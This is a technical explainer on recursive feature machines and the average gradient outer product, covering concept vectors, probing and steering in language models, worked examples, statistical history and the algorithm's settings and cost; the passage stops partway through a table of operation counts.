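# Recursive feature machines and the average gradient outer product: finding low-dimensional feature subspaces in neural networks

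## What does it mean to find a feature direction inside a neural network?

A recursive feature machine (RFM) is a machine-learning algorithm that fits a predictor to data and finds the few directions in the data that its predictions depend on. Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole, Pandit and Belkin described it in the journal *Science* in 2024. It relies on a matrix called the average gradient outer product (AGOP), which measures how strongly a fitted function's output changes as its input moves in each direction. Researchers use RFMs and the AGOP to explain how neural networks learn and, since 2025, to locate concepts such as dishonesty or harmfulness inside large language models.

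### Activations and directions

A neural network computes its output in stages called layers. Each layer takes a vector (a list of numbers) from the layer before it and computes a new one. A language model first splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector. Each layer then updates every token's vector using the vectors of the tokens before it, and a final step converts the result into probabilities for the next token. The vector a layer computes for a token is called an activation.

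These vectors are long. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the smallest of Meta's Llama 3 language models has 32 layers, each producing a vector of 4,096 numbers per token, and the largest has 126 layers with vectors of 16,384 numbers. Even the smallest model therefore produces about 131,000 numbers per token, and a single number seldom has an obvious meaning.

Geometrically, an activation h is a point in a space with 4,096 axes. A direction v in that space is a list of 4,096 weights, whose squares by convention add up to one. The position of h along v is the weighted sum

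v·h = v₁h₁ + v₂h₂ + … + v₄₀₉₆h₄₀₉₆

and this single number is the projection of h onto v. If all weights but one are zero, the projection is just one entry of the activation. In general it mixes all of them. Two directions stand at right angles when the weighted sum of one with the other is zero, and moving an activation along one of them then leaves its projection onto the other unchanged.

### A hypothesis with exceptions

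Most searches for meaningful directions start from the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a network represents a concept, such as the sentiment of a review, as a direction in activation space. The projection of an activation onto that direction shows how strongly the concept is present. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) writes an activation as a sum, h = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ, with one vector for each concept it encodes. A space with 4,096 dimensions can represent more than 4,096 concepts, because although at most 4,096 directions can be exactly perpendicular to one another, far more can be nearly perpendicular. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) derives, in a mathematical model of the hypothesis, that a layer can hold exponentially more linearly readable features than it has neurons.

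The evidence for the hypothesis depends a good deal on how one defines the concept. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Nanda and colleagues on a small network that had learned from records of the board game Othello. They trained linear classifiers to tell from the network's activations whether a square held a black or a white stone, and these reached 62–75% accuracy. When the labels were changed to "my stone" and "your stone", accuracy on the same activations rose to 99%.

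Lee and colleagues separate a strong version of the hypothesis, in which all features that a network uses are directions, from a weak one, in which some are. Counterexamples refute the strong version, but the weak one is hard to refute because a defender can always reply that the feature in a counterexample is not one of the "some". Lee and colleagues propose stating the claim for one model, layer, feature and dataset at a time. They also note that existing proofs cover only a model's last layer, while experiments find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers.

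The days of the week are the best-known counterexample. Engels and colleagues, in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), found that language models arrange the seven days around a circle, and that two models use this circle when they add days to a date. A circle is two-dimensional, so no single direction can represent it. It is less clear whether the circle is continuous or just seven separate points. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, moved activations around the circle at an early layer of Llama-3.1-8B. The model's output barely changed near each weekday and changed quickly in between, as one would expect from seven separate states. Hours of the day, which might have filled the gaps, varied almost entirely outside the plane of the circle. On either reading, the concept occupies a small subspace, and a method that returns one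 direction would miss part of it.

### Functions of a few weighted sums

A subspace is the set of all points that one can reach by combining a few given directions. To say that a quantity depends only on a small subspace, write it as

f(x) = g(Ux)

Here x is a vector of d numbers, U is a matrix with r rows, and r is much smaller than d. Each row of U holds d weights, so Ux is a list of r weighted sums of the numbers in x, and g can be any function of those sums. The linear combinations of the rows of U make up the relevant subspace, a term that *Gaussian Partitioning for Reliable Learning of Multi-Index Models* (2026) uses for functions with yes-or-no values. Bruna and Hsu (2025) call it the index space in *Survey on algorithms for multi-index models*.

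Suppose an online supermarket sells 10,000 products, and an order is a vector x of 10,000 quantities. The delivery fee rises with the order's total weight, and the customer gets a percentage off the fee that grows with the total price. The fee therefore depends on the 10,000 quantities only through two weighted sums. One row of U lists the products' weights, the other lists their prices, and g computes the fee from the two totals. If the customer swaps a jar of honey for a jar of jam with the same weight and price, the change in x is at right angles to both rows of U, so the fee stays the same.

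Three properties of the example carry over to neural networks.

- The function g need not be linear. In the supermarket the discount multiplies the weight charge, so the effect of an extra kilogram depends on how much the customer has spent.
- The data can determine the subspace but not the individual rows. One could replace "price" and "weight" by "price plus weight" and "price minus weight", adjust g, and obtain the same fees. Bruna and Hsu accordingly take the subspace as the thing to estimate, and they require U to have as few rows as possible, because anyone can pad it with superfluous ones.
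- The inputs must vary enough. If price were proportional to weight for every product on sale, no number of orders would show which of the two mattered.

An equivalent definition uses gradients. The gradient of f at a point x is the vector of its slopes, one for each input, and it points in the direction in which f rises fastest. A smooth function f has the form g(Ux) exactly when its gradient lies in the relevant subspace at every point (Tansley, Massart and Cartis, 2025, *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks*). In the supermarket example, every gradient is a mixture of the price list and the weight list. Someone who could observe gradients at many different orders could therefore work out the subspace without knowing g, and the AGOP exploits this.

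For a language model, x is an activation and f(x) is the strength of a concept in the text. When r = 1, a single direction is enough. Representing the days of the week takes at least r = 2.

### Finding a concept vector, and using it

A concept vector is a unit direction in activation space that represents a concept, whatever method produced it. It is usually computed from labelled texts. In *Aggregate and conquer* (2025), which brought RFMs to language models, Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues wanted to distinguish Isaac Newton, the physicist, from Cam Newton, the American football player. They took sentences from the two men's Wikipedia articles, wrote prompts asking whether each sentence was a fact about Isaac Newton, and labelled the prompts 1 or 0. They then ran the prompts through the model and recorded the last token's activation at every layer. Three older methods compute a direction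 from labelled activations like these.

A linear probe is a linear or logistic regression that predicts the label from the activation. It has one weight for each of the activation's 4,096 numbers, and the list of weights is the direction. This direction is perpendicular to the boundary between the two classes (*Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, 2026). With thousands of weights and only a few hundred examples, many different probes fit the training labels perfectly, so the penalty on large weights affects which one training produces.

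Difference in means needs no fitting. It subtracts the average activation on texts without the concept from the average activation on texts with it.

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which a set of points varies most, without using labels. Beaglehole and colleagues describe a version that looks for a concept's direction using matched pairs of texts, one with the concept and one without. It subtracts one text's activation from the other's in each pair, flips the sign of each difference at random, and takes the direction in which the differences vary most.

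A concept vector c then has two uses. Detection means predicting from activations whether a text has a given property, in the simplest case by computing the projection c·h and comparing it with a threshold. Steering means adding a multiple of the vector while the model runs,

h′ = h + εc

so as to change what the model writes. Beaglehole and colleagues add it at every token and, in most of their experiments, in every layer, with a separate vector for each layer. The number ε sets the strength, and the experimenter has to find it by trial. For translation between human languages they tried values from 0.2 to 0.7 on Llama-3.1-8B and from 4 to 9 on Gemma-2-9B, a model of similar size from Google.

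### Eigenvectors and kernel ridge regression

PCA and RFMs both obtain their directions as eigenvectors of a matrix. Multiplying a vector by a matrix usually changes both its length and its direction. An eigenvector v of a matrix A is a vector that the multiplication only stretches, shrinks or reverses:

Av = λv

A matrix multiplies each of its eigenvectors by a factor λ, called the eigenvalue. A symmetric d × d matrix, which stays the same when flipped across its diagonal, has d eigenvectors at right angles to one another. For example, the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) has eigenvectors (1, 1), with eigenvalue 3, and (1, −1), with eigenvalue 1.

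Eigenvectors are useful here because they rank directions. For a unit vector z, zᵀAz measures how much of A lies along z, and the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue maximizes it. If A is the covariance matrix of the data, which records how the entries vary together, zᵀAz is the variance along z and the leading eigenvector is the first principal component. If A is the AGOP, zᵀAz measures how strongly the function responds to a small push along z, as Tansley and colleagues show. When a few eigenvalues are large and the rest are close to zero, a low-dimensional subspace accounts for nearly all of the variance or response. An eigenvector's sign is arbitrary, because −v satisfies the equation whenever v does, so someone who wants to steer toward honesty and away from lying must use the labels to choose the sign.

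The remaining tool is a predictor that can bend. Linear methods fail on some quite simple targets. Bruna and Hsu give the case of a target equal to the square of a weighted sum: with inputs spread symmetrically around zero, the rising and falling halves of the curve cancel, and a classical linear estimate of the direction averages out to nothing. Kernel ridge regression can fit such a curve. It stores the n training points x₁, …, xₙ and predicts the value at a new point z from its similarity to each:

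f(z) = α₁K(z, x₁) + … + αₙK(z, xₙ), with α = (K + μI)⁻¹y

The kernel K(z, xᵢ) is a similarity score. In the version that Beaglehole and colleagues use, it equals 1 when the two points coincide and falls toward 0 as they move apart. In the formula for α, y is the list of training labels, K is the n-by-n table of similarities among the training points, and I is the identity matrix. The penalty μ keeps the fit smooth, so that a single odd example does not distort it too much. Finding α requires solving one system of linear equations, with no gradual training. An ordinary distance weights every input direction equally, but an RFM reweights the directions between one fit and the next.

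### Prediction and influence

Anyone who proposes a concept vector has to show that the direction predicts the concept in texts that weren't used to find it, and that moving activations along it changes the model's behaviour in the intended way. Lee and colleagues insist that these claims are logically distinct. A probe can show that an activation contains information about a concept, but not that later layers use it.

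In practice, the direction that best detects a concept can differ from the one that best steers the model. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, built a graded series of directions between the difference in means and a discriminant that corrects for the spread within each class, and tested them all on three language models. They compared steering effects at an equal amount of disturbance to the model's predictions on neutral text, so that no direction could score better merely by disturbing the model more. For both truthfulness and sentiment, in every model, the best steering direction lay closer to the difference in means than the best detection direction did. The pattern held in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. They computed these directions from a formula, so the result may not extend to trained probes.

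Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, did include trained probes, and they offer part of an explanation. Across four language models and 50 concepts, they measured how sensitive the output was to small changes in an activation. The sensitivity was concentrated in the equivalent of 23 to 47 directions, depending on the model, or about 1% of the dimensions. Difference-in-means vectors had 26% more influence on the output than linear probes. When they confined the probes to the sensitive directions, median steering performance rose by 17% to 118%, depending on the model, while detection accuracy fell by 3%. The sensitive directions also varied with context, and a vector that promoted its concept in one text could suppress it in another.

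## What is the average gradient outer product?

The average gradient outer product (AGOP) of a function is a square matrix that summarizes the function's gradients over a set of data points. Let f take a vector of d numbers and return a single number. Its gradient ∇f(x) is a column of d slopes, one per input. Multiplying that column by its own transpose gives the outer product ∇f(x)∇f(x)ᵀ, a d × d table in which the entry in row i and column j is slope i times slope j. The AGOP is the average of these tables over n data points:

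G = (1/n) Σ ∇f(xᵢ)∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ

For activations of 4,096 numbers, G has about 16.8 million entries.

Taking the outer product of each gradient with itself before averaging keeps slopes of opposite sign from cancelling. For example, f(x) = x² has slope −2 at x = −1 and slope 2 at x = 1. The average slope over those two points is 0, as if x did not matter, but the average squared slope is 4.

Many predictors have several outputs, for instance one score for each of c classes. Each output then has its own gradient, and stacking the gradients as rows gives a c × d matrix called the Jacobian, J(x). Tomàs, Mallinar and Belkin (2026), in *Breaking Data Symmetry is Needed For Generalization in Feature Learning Kernels*, define the AGOP for this case as

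G = (1/n) Σ J(xᵢ)ᵀJ(xᵢ)

JᵀJ is the sum of the outer products of the c output gradients, so G is the sum of the AGOPs of the separate outputs. An output whose scores span a wider range therefore tends to contribute more to G. The order of the factors matters because JJᵀ would be a c × c matrix that compares outputs with one another. Pasternak (2025) writes the product as JJᵀ in *K-Inverse-RFM*, which gives a d × d matrix only if J has one row per input coordinate.

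### Entries, eigenvectors and eigenvalues

The diagonal entry of G for input i is the average squared slope along that input, which Pasternak treats as the input's importance. If an input never affects the output, its row and column in G contain only zeros, so multiplying the data by G removes that input.

The off-diagonal entry for inputs i and j is the average product of their slopes. It is positive when, at a given point, raising either input tends to move the output the same way, and negative when they tend to move it opposite ways. These entries let G pick out directions that mix several inputs.

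*Active subspace methods in theory and practice* (Constantine, Dow and Wang, 2013) gives a two-input example, f(x₁, x₂) = exp(0.7x₁ + 0.3x₂), with both inputs between −1 and 1. Standard sensitivity analysis scores each input separately. A common variance-based score is 0.1915 for x₁ and 0.0361 for x₂, which ranks x₁ as more important but doesn't show that the function changes in only one direction. The gradient at every point is a multiple of (0.7, 0.3), so G is a positive number times the matrix with rows (0.49, 0.21) and (0.21, 0.09). One eigenvector points along (0.7, 0.3). The other points along (0.3, −0.7) and has eigenvalue zero, so the function is constant in that direction. The diagonal entries of G alone are not enough to show this.

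The meaning of the eigenvalues follows from one line of algebra. For a unit vector z, the number z·∇f(x) is the slope of f at x in the direction z, and

zᵀGz = (1/n) Σ (z·∇f(xᵢ))²

If z is an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ, the left side equals λ, so each eigenvalue is the mean squared slope along its eigenvector, as Constantine and colleagues prove. It cannot be negative, and it is zero only if f has no slope in that direction at any data point. The d eigenvalues add up to the average squared length of the gradient. If the first two make up 95% of the total, the other directions account for 5% of the squared slope.

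Constantine and colleagues also point out that applying PCA to the gradients, without first subtracting their mean, gives the eigenvectors of G. Ordinary PCA is applied to the data, so it does not depend on the function.

Squaring gives steep regions a lot of weight. A slope of 10 at 1% of the points contributes as much to G as a slope of 1 at all of them. Squaring also removes the sign, so f and −f have the same AGOP, which is another reason to choose an eigenvector's sign from the labels.

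### The range lies in the relevant subspace

Suppose that f depends on its input only through r weighted sums, f(x) = g(Ux). By the chain rule,

∇f(x) = Uᵀ∇g(Ux)

so every gradient is a weighted sum of the rows of U, with the slopes of g as the weights. Putting this into the definition and taking the expected value over the data distribution gives

G = Uᵀ E[∇g∇gᵀ] U

If S is the r × r matrix in the middle, then Gv = Uᵀ(SUv) for any vector v, which is again a weighted sum of the rows of U. The range of G, meaning the set of all vectors Gv, therefore lies inside the relevant subspace, and so does every eigenvector with a non-zero eigenvalue. If v is at right angles to all the rows of U, then Uv = 0 and Gv = 0. G has at most r non-zero eigenvalues, however large d is.

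Zhu, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Average Gradient Outer Product in kernel regression provably recovers the central subspace*, start from this identity and add that the range is the whole relevant subspace in nondegenerate cases. When the rows of U are linearly independent, "nondegenerate" means S is invertible. For any vector w of r numbers, wᵀSw is the mean squared slope of g along w, so S is not invertible exactly when g is flat along some nonzero w throughout the data.

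This can happen in several ways. U may contain a superfluous row, such as a list of product volumes in the supermarket example when the delivery fee ignores volume. Or g may depend on a quantity only where there are no data. If weight affected the fee only above 30 kilograms and no order in the dataset weighed that much, the weight list would drop out of G. The sample can also be too small, since each data point adds a matrix of rank one, so n points cannot span more than n directions. But when the function has only one relevant direction, Constantine and colleagues note that a single nonzero gradient is enough to find it.

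Step functions also pose a problem, because a rule that returns 1 when a concept is present and 0 when it is absent has zero slope everywhere except at the jump, where the slope is undefined. Its gradients therefore give no information about where the boundary is. To compute a useful AGOP from yes-or-no labels, one first needs a predictor with a smooth score.

For the supermarket's 10,000 products, G would have two non-zero eigenvalues if the orders were varied enough. Their eigenvectors would span the same plane as the price and weight lists, but each eigenvector would usually be a mixture of the two.

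### A worked example: x₁x₂

Let x be a point in three dimensions whose coordinates x₁, x₂ and x₃ are independent standard normal variables, with mean 0 and variance 1, and let f(x) = x₁x₂. The slope along x₁ is x₂, the slope along x₂ is x₁, and the slope along x₃ is 0, so the gradient is (x₂, x₁, 0). Its outer product is the matrix with rows

(x₂², x₁x₂, 0)
(x₁x₂, x₁², 0)
(0, 0, 0)

Both x₁² and x₂² average 1. The product x₁x₂ averages 0, because the coordinates are independent and have mean zero. Therefore

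G = diag(1, 1, 0)

where diag(1, 1, 0) is the matrix with those numbers on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The range of G is the plane of the first two coordinates, which is the relevant subspace, and x₃ has dropped out.

Two simpler methods fail to identify the relevant coordinates here. The average gradient is (0, 0, 0). The weights in a linear regression of f on x also all approach zero as the sample grows, because x₁x₂ is uncorrelated with each coordinate.

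The two non-zero eigenvalues are equal, so every direction in the plane is an eigenvector. The top eigenvector of a sample AGOP would therefore be a direction in the plane that depends on chance. A second sample could give quite a different direction, even though the plane itself is well determined.

G can change with the data even when f stays the same. If x₁ and x₂ have correlation ρ, the off-diagonal entry becomes ρ, and the eigenvalues are 1 + ρ along (1, 1, 0) and 1 − ρ along (1, −1, 0). At ρ = 0.9 the eigenvalues are 1.9 and 0.1, and keeping only the leading eigenvector would lose one of the two relevant directions. At ρ = 1 the smaller eigenvalue is zero, so G has no component along (1, −1, 0).

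G also depends on the units of the inputs. Recording x₁ in units ten times smaller makes its values ten times larger and reduces the slope along it to a tenth. With independent coordinates, G becomes diag(0.01, 1, 0), and its leading eigenvector points along x₂. Rescaling the inputs before fitting can therefore change which direction comes first.

### The function behind the gradients

In the example above f was known, but in practice we only have labels at a finite number of points. We must first fit a predictor, and G then describes that predictor, not f. The range proof no longer applies exactly, because a fitted function usually has some slope in irrelevant directions too. Instead of r non-zero eigenvalues followed by zeros, G then has large eigenvalues followed by small ones, and we have to choose how many to keep.

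Zhu and colleagues remark that naively estimating gradients in high dimensions is typically no easier than learning the whole function. But they prove that for kernel ridge regression, under conditions on the data and the target, the leading eigenvectors of the average gradient outer product can recover the relevant subspace while the predictions are still poor. Evidently, a predictor can be sensitive to the right directions even when it is wrong about how the output depends on them.

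Researchers on neural networks use the AGOP with three different functions, and discussions of the method easily run them together.

| Function | Differentiated with respect to | What the leading eigenvectors describe |
|---|---|---|
| A whole network | its input, such as the pixels of an image | which changes to the input most affect the network's output |
| The part of a network from a given layer onward | the vector entering that layer | which changes to that vector most affect the network's output |
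| A separate predictor fitted to activations | the activations | which changes to an activation most affect the predictor's score |

The AGOP of a whole network can show that the network relies on the wrong evidence. Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, trained a network on 40,000 photographs of faces to recognize lipstick, and it reached 90.79% accuracy on test images. The diagonal of the AGOP, which has one entry per pixel value, was unexpectedly large around the eyes. Further tests confirmed that the network relied more on the eyes than on the lips, as the AGOP had indicated. Replacing the lips in all test images with those of one person lowered accuracy by 3.66%, while replacing the eyes lowered it by 27.22%, to slightly above chance.

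The same authors also cut the network at a layer and treat the rest of it as a function of the vector entering that layer. They compare the resulting matrix, which measures how the network responds to changes in that vector, with the layer's weights. Shafran and Geva measured this kind of sensitivity in language models.

In their work on concepts in language models, Beaglehole and colleagues fit a separate predictor to the recorded activations and differentiate it to compute G. G depends on the language model only through those activations. Its eigenvectors therefore describe the directions the predictor is sensitive to, and the later layers of the language model may respond to different directions.

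The two can differ. Suppose that an activation has two entries, h₁ and h₂, both always equal to the strength of the concept in the training texts, but the model's later layers use only h₁. Linear regression with a penalty on large weights would give both entries the same weight, so its AGOP would have the leading eigenvector (1, 1)/√2. The leading eigenvector of the later layers' AGOP would be (1, 0). The predictor's direction would detect the concept perfectly in similar texts. Adding it to the activation would also steer the model, but only through its first component, so the effect would be about 71% as strong as adding a vector of the same length along h₁ alone. In a real model the overlap could be larger or much smaller, and only an intervention on the model can show which.

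### Statistical ancestry

The AGOP predates its use on neural networks by several decades. It grew out of work in econometrics and statistics on functions with a single relevant direction, f(x) = g(β·x). Powell, Stock and Stoker, in *Semiparametric estimation of index coefficients*, observe that the gradient of such a function is proportional to β at every x, so any weighted average of gradients is too. The length of β is undetermined, because g can be adjusted to offset any rescaling of β. Härdle and Stoker (1987), in *Investigating Smooth Multiple Regression by the Method of Average Derivatives*, showed how to estimate β up to scale from average gradients without specifying the shape of g.

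The average gradient is a single vector, so it can identify at most one direction even when a function depends on several. It is also zero when positive and negative slopes cancel, as they do for x₁x₂ with standard normal inputs. In *Remarks on Sliced Inverse Regression*, Härdle and Tsybakov (1991) noted that all previous work on average derivatives had concerned one direction, and they sketched a matrix version for several. They were commenting on sliced inverse regression, a rival method by Ker-Chau Li that groups data points by output value and averages the inputs within each group. This method needs no gradients and is very simple to compute, but it depends heavily on how the inputs are distributed. Härdle and Tsybakov warned of trouble when, for example, the inputs come from a mixture of two normal distributions. The method also finds neither direction for x₁x₂ with standard normal inputs,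 because (x₁, x₂) and (−x₁, −x₂) give the same output and cancel within every group.

Samarov's *Exploring Regression Structure Using Nonparametric Functional Estimation* (1993) studied averages built from the derivatives of a regression function. Statisticians later used the leading eigenvectors of the gradient's expected outer product with itself as a basis for the relevant subspace, with the eigenvalues showing how much the function varies along each. The difficulty was always estimating the gradients. The outer product of gradients method fits a linear regression around each data point and uses its coefficients as the gradient there. This requires a lot of computation when there are many input variables, and it is unreliable where a point has few close neighbours.

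In machine learning the matrix became known as the expected gradient outer product (EGOP). It differs from the AGOP only in using an expectation over the data distribution instead of an average over a sample. Earlier work had estimated the slope along each coordinate separately and used the results to weight the inputs. The thesis *Discriminative Learning of Similarity and Group Equivariant Representations* (2018) extended this to the full matrix, including the off-diagonal entries, and used it to improve classification and regression. It did not assume that the function depends on only a few directions, since reweighting all directions can help even when every one matters somewhat. The gradients need not be very accurate for this purpose. One can make a rough kernel fit f and estimate its slope at x along each axis i as (f(x + teᵢ) − f(x − teᵢ))/2t, where t is a small step and eᵢ is the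 unit vector along that axis. *The Expected Jacobian Outerproduct* (2020) extended the idea to problems with more than two classes.

Engineers use the same matrix to simplify computer simulations. Constantine and colleagues call the span of its leading eigenvectors the active subspace, a term from Russi's 2010 doctoral thesis, and they applied it to a physical model with 100 random parameters. They assume the simulation can be differentiated directly, so G describes the function of interest itself. Differentiating a neural network is similar. When one instead fits a predictor to a language model's activations, G is only as good as the fit, as in the statistical work.

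Radhakrishnan and colleagues acknowledge that the AGOP is linked to the EGOP for a network's first layer and a single output. They stress that one can compute the AGOP from any predictor, which let them train by alternating between fitting a predictor and recomputing the AGOP.

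## How does a recursive feature machine work, and what does it cost?

Radhakrishnan and colleagues built the recursive feature machine around kernel ridge regression, which cannot learn by itself which inputs matter. An ordinary kernel measures similarity without using the labels, so a thousand irrelevant inputs can outweigh two relevant ones.

### The algorithm

The feature matrix M enters the kernel through the distance between points. Beaglehole and colleagues, in their work on language models, use the Laplace kernel

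K_M(x, z) = exp(−ρ/L), with ρ = √((x − z)ᵀM(x − z))

If M is the identity matrix, ρ is the ordinary distance. If M = diag(4, 1), a difference in the first input counts twice as much as an equal difference in the second. In general, M stretches distances along each of its eigenvectors by the square root of the eigenvalue. M must have no negative eigenvalues, because otherwise ρ² would be negative for some pairs of points. An AGOP never has any. The bandwidth L sets how quickly similarity falls with distance.

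The algorithm then runs as follows.

1. Set M = I, so that all directions count equally.
2. Fit kernel ridge regression with this kernel: compute the table of similarities between training points and solve for the weights α. This gives the predictor f(z) = Σ αᵢK_M(z, xᵢ).
3. Compute the AGOP of f over the training points, G.
4. Replace M by G, or by a power Gˢ. Raising a matrix to a power keeps its eigenvectors and raises each eigenvalue to that power.
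5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for a set number of rounds, and keep the round whose predictor makes the smallest error on validation data, meaning labelled examples that played no part in the fitting.

Many implementations multiply the data by M^(1/2) instead of changing the kernel. This is equivalent because ρ is the ordinary distance between M^(1/2)x and M^(1/2)z. Each round therefore fits the same kind of predictor to a stretched copy of the data.

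### The gradient of the kernel

Step 3 needs the slope of f, and for the Laplace kernel there is a formula for it. Differentiating the similarity between z and one training point xᵢ gives

∇K_M(z, xᵢ) = −K_M(z, xᵢ) · M(z − xᵢ) / (Lρᵢ)

where ρᵢ is the weighted distance between the two. When M = I, this vector points from z toward xᵢ, since similarity rises as the points approach each other. Adding up the contributions of all training points gives

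∇f(z) = −(1/L) M Σ αᵢK_M(z, xᵢ)(z − xᵢ)/ρᵢ

The formula breaks down when z = xᵢ, because it then divides zero by zero. The Laplace kernel has a sharp peak there, where its slope jumps from 1 to −1 in one dimension with L = 1. This case always arises because the algorithm computes gradients at the training points, and each gradient includes the point's own term. Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025) leave out that term in *xRFM*, a paper on running the algorithm on large tables of data. This is reasonable because the slopes on opposite sides of the peak cancel.

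Tomàs and colleagues use the Gaussian kernel exp(−ρ²/L) and the quadratic kernel (xᵀMz)² instead. Both are smooth everywhere, so they need no such rule.

### Directions that cannot return

In the formula for ∇f(z), everything after the factor −1/L is M times a vector. If we write the gradient at xᵢ as Mvᵢ, the AGOP becomes

G = M [(1/n) Σ vᵢvᵢᵀ] M

If a direction u has weight exactly zero, uᵀMu = 0, its weight stays zero in every later round. Because M has no negative eigenvalues, uᵀMu = 0 implies Mu = 0, so moving along u changes no distance and therefore no prediction. The predictor then has no slope along u, which means Gu = 0, and taking a power of G does not change this. The same holds for the Gaussian and quadratic kernels. A very small but nonzero weight can still rise again if vᵢ is large.

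With language-model activations, M gives most directions a weight of exactly zero after the first round. When M = I, every gradient is a weighted sum of differences between training points, xᵢ − xⱼ. With 400 activations, at most 399 of these differences are linearly independent, so at least 3,697 of the 4,096 dimensions get zero weight and keep it in later rounds. Every concept vector with a non-zero eigenvalue is therefore a combination of these differences. Losing the other directions does not affect predictions on the training texts, whose activations do not differ along them. But if the activations of new texts do differ along them, those differences cannot affect the predictor's score.

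### One round by hand

Suppose the four training points are the corners of a square, (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the label is the first coordinate, so the second is irrelevant. We set L = 2 and μ = 0.

In the first round the predictor matches all four labels exactly, but its gradient at (1, 1) is (0.36, −0.13). The slope along x₂ should be zero. It is not, because (1, −1) has the same label as (1, 1), and the similarity to that neighbour falls as x₂ rises. The slopes at the other three corners have the same sizes, and their signs make the off-diagonal entries cancel. The result is

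G = diag(0.127, 0.017)

After one round, x₁ has about 7.6 times the weight of x₂. If we divide G by its largest entry, use the result as M and repeat, the weight of x₂ relative to x₁ goes from 0.13 to 0.092, then to 0.075, and settles near 0.05. Most of the drop comes in the first round. The irrelevant input x₂ always keeps some weight, because four points do not determine the function well enough in the gaps between those points. Whether that weight disappears with more data depends on the target and the kernel, which the recovery theorems cover.

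### What the settings do

The bandwidth L sets how far a training point's influence reaches. At a weighted distance of L the similarity is 0.37, and at 5L it is below 0.01. The gradient at a point reflects its nearest neighbours when L is small and the whole training set when L is large. Whether a given L is small or large depends on the scale of the data. If each of 4,096 inputs has variance 1 and they are uncorrelated, two random points are about 91 apart, and with L = 10 their similarity is about 0.0001. If we rescale every point to length 1, no two points are more than 2 apart, and with the same L every similarity is above 0.8.

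The scale of M matters in the same way. Multiplying all labels by 10 multiplies the slopes by 10 and G by 100. All distances in the next round then grow tenfold, which has the same effect as dividing L by 10. The basic algorithm does not correct for this. xRFM divides M by its largest entry after each round, and it can also adjust L to the median distance between points.

With a ridge penalty of μ = 0, the predictor fits every training label exactly, including any wrong ones. As μ becomes very large, α becomes proportional to y, and each prediction becomes proportional to a sum of the training labels weighted by similarity. A larger penalty can also slow the change in M. Radhakrishnan and colleagues used it this way on aeroplane and truck photographs in which a small star in the corner revealed the class. With a penalty of 0.0025, M converged on the star over three rounds. Without the penalty,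 one round was enough for 100% accuracy on the test images.

The power s sets how strongly the AGOP reweights the inputs. If G has eigenvalues 100 and 1, M = G stretches the first direction ten times as much as the second, whereas M = G^(1/2) stretches it only about three times as much. The power also affects how quickly differences build up over the rounds, because M appears twice in the formula for G. Suppose the vectors vᵢ are equally spread in all directions, and one direction has weight 0.1 in M relative to a leading direction with weight 1. Its relative weight in G is then 0.01. With s = 1, the next M keeps that value, so the relative weights are squared every round, whereas s = 1/2 returns the weight to 0.1. Directions that matter for predicting the labels are usually protected from this shrinkage, because the predictor must have a slope there to match the labels, and the vᵢ grow to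 provide it.

Published values of the power can't always be compared directly because the formulas differ. Tomàs and colleagues give s = 1/2 as the common choice, with M inside the kernel as above. Beaglehole and colleagues give 1/4 or 1/2 as typical for RFMs, but in that formula they multiply the data by M instead of M^(1/2), which doubles the effective power. Their 1/4 and 1/2 therefore correspond to s = 1/2 and s = 1 here.

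The number of rounds is usually small, but it varies with the task.

| Experiments | Kernel | Bandwidth | Ridge penalty | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radhakrishnan and colleagues, 121 tabular datasets | Laplace | 10 | 0.001 to 10 | up to 5 |
| Tomàs and colleagues, modular addition | Gaussian | 2.5 | none | 60 |
| xRFM, 300 tabular datasets | a family that includes the Laplace kernel | 1 to 200 | 0.000001 to 1 | typically up to 10 |

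Where the table gives a range, the experimenters searched it and used validation data to pick a value. Validation measures only how well the predictor predicts, so the round it selects may not have the best directions. In the xRFM pseudocode, the algorithm returns the best predictor together with the M used to fit it, which is one update older than that predictor's own AGOP. If the first round's predictor is best, this M is the identity matrix, and its eigenvectors carry no information. Getting a direction therefore requires computing the AGOP of the selected predictor.

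Radhakrishnan and colleagues sometimes subtract the mean gradient from every gradient before forming the outer products. This would be a poor choice for a concept that a network represents linearly. The gradient of a linear predictor is the same at every point, so subtracting the mean makes the AGOP zero.

### Keeping only the diagonal

A common variant sets all off-diagonal entries of M to zero after each round. M then holds one weight per input variable, and computing it takes about nd operations instead of nd². Beaglehole and colleagues use validation data to choose between the full matrix and the diagonal. They argue that the diagonal suits tabular data because each column, such as a house's longitude or a patient's age, has its own meaning.

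In activations, however, a concept direction usually mixes many entries. The diagonal variant can discard entries that do not matter, but it cannot find such a direction. Suppose the target depends only on h₁ + h₂. The full AGOP is proportional to the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, 1), which gives the direction (1, −1) zero weight. Its diagonal alone is proportional to the identity matrix, which weights (1, 1) and (1, −1) equally.

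### Counting the operations

The computation needed for each round depends on the number of training examples, n, and the length of each vector, d. The table below counts a multiplication and its addition as one operation and leaves out constant factors. The last column is for a typical concept-vector problem, with 400 labelled prompts and activations of 4,096 numbers.

| Step | Operations | n = 400, d = 4,096 |
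|---|---|---|
| Distances between all pairs of points | n²d | 7 × 10⁸ |
| Solving for α | n³ | 6 × 10⁷ |
| Gradients: summing over training points | n²d | 7 × 10⁸ |
| Gradients: multiplying by M | nd² | 7 × 10⁹ |
| Averaging the outer products | nd² | 7 × 10⁹ |
| Full eigendecomposition of G | d³ | 7 × 10¹⁰ |

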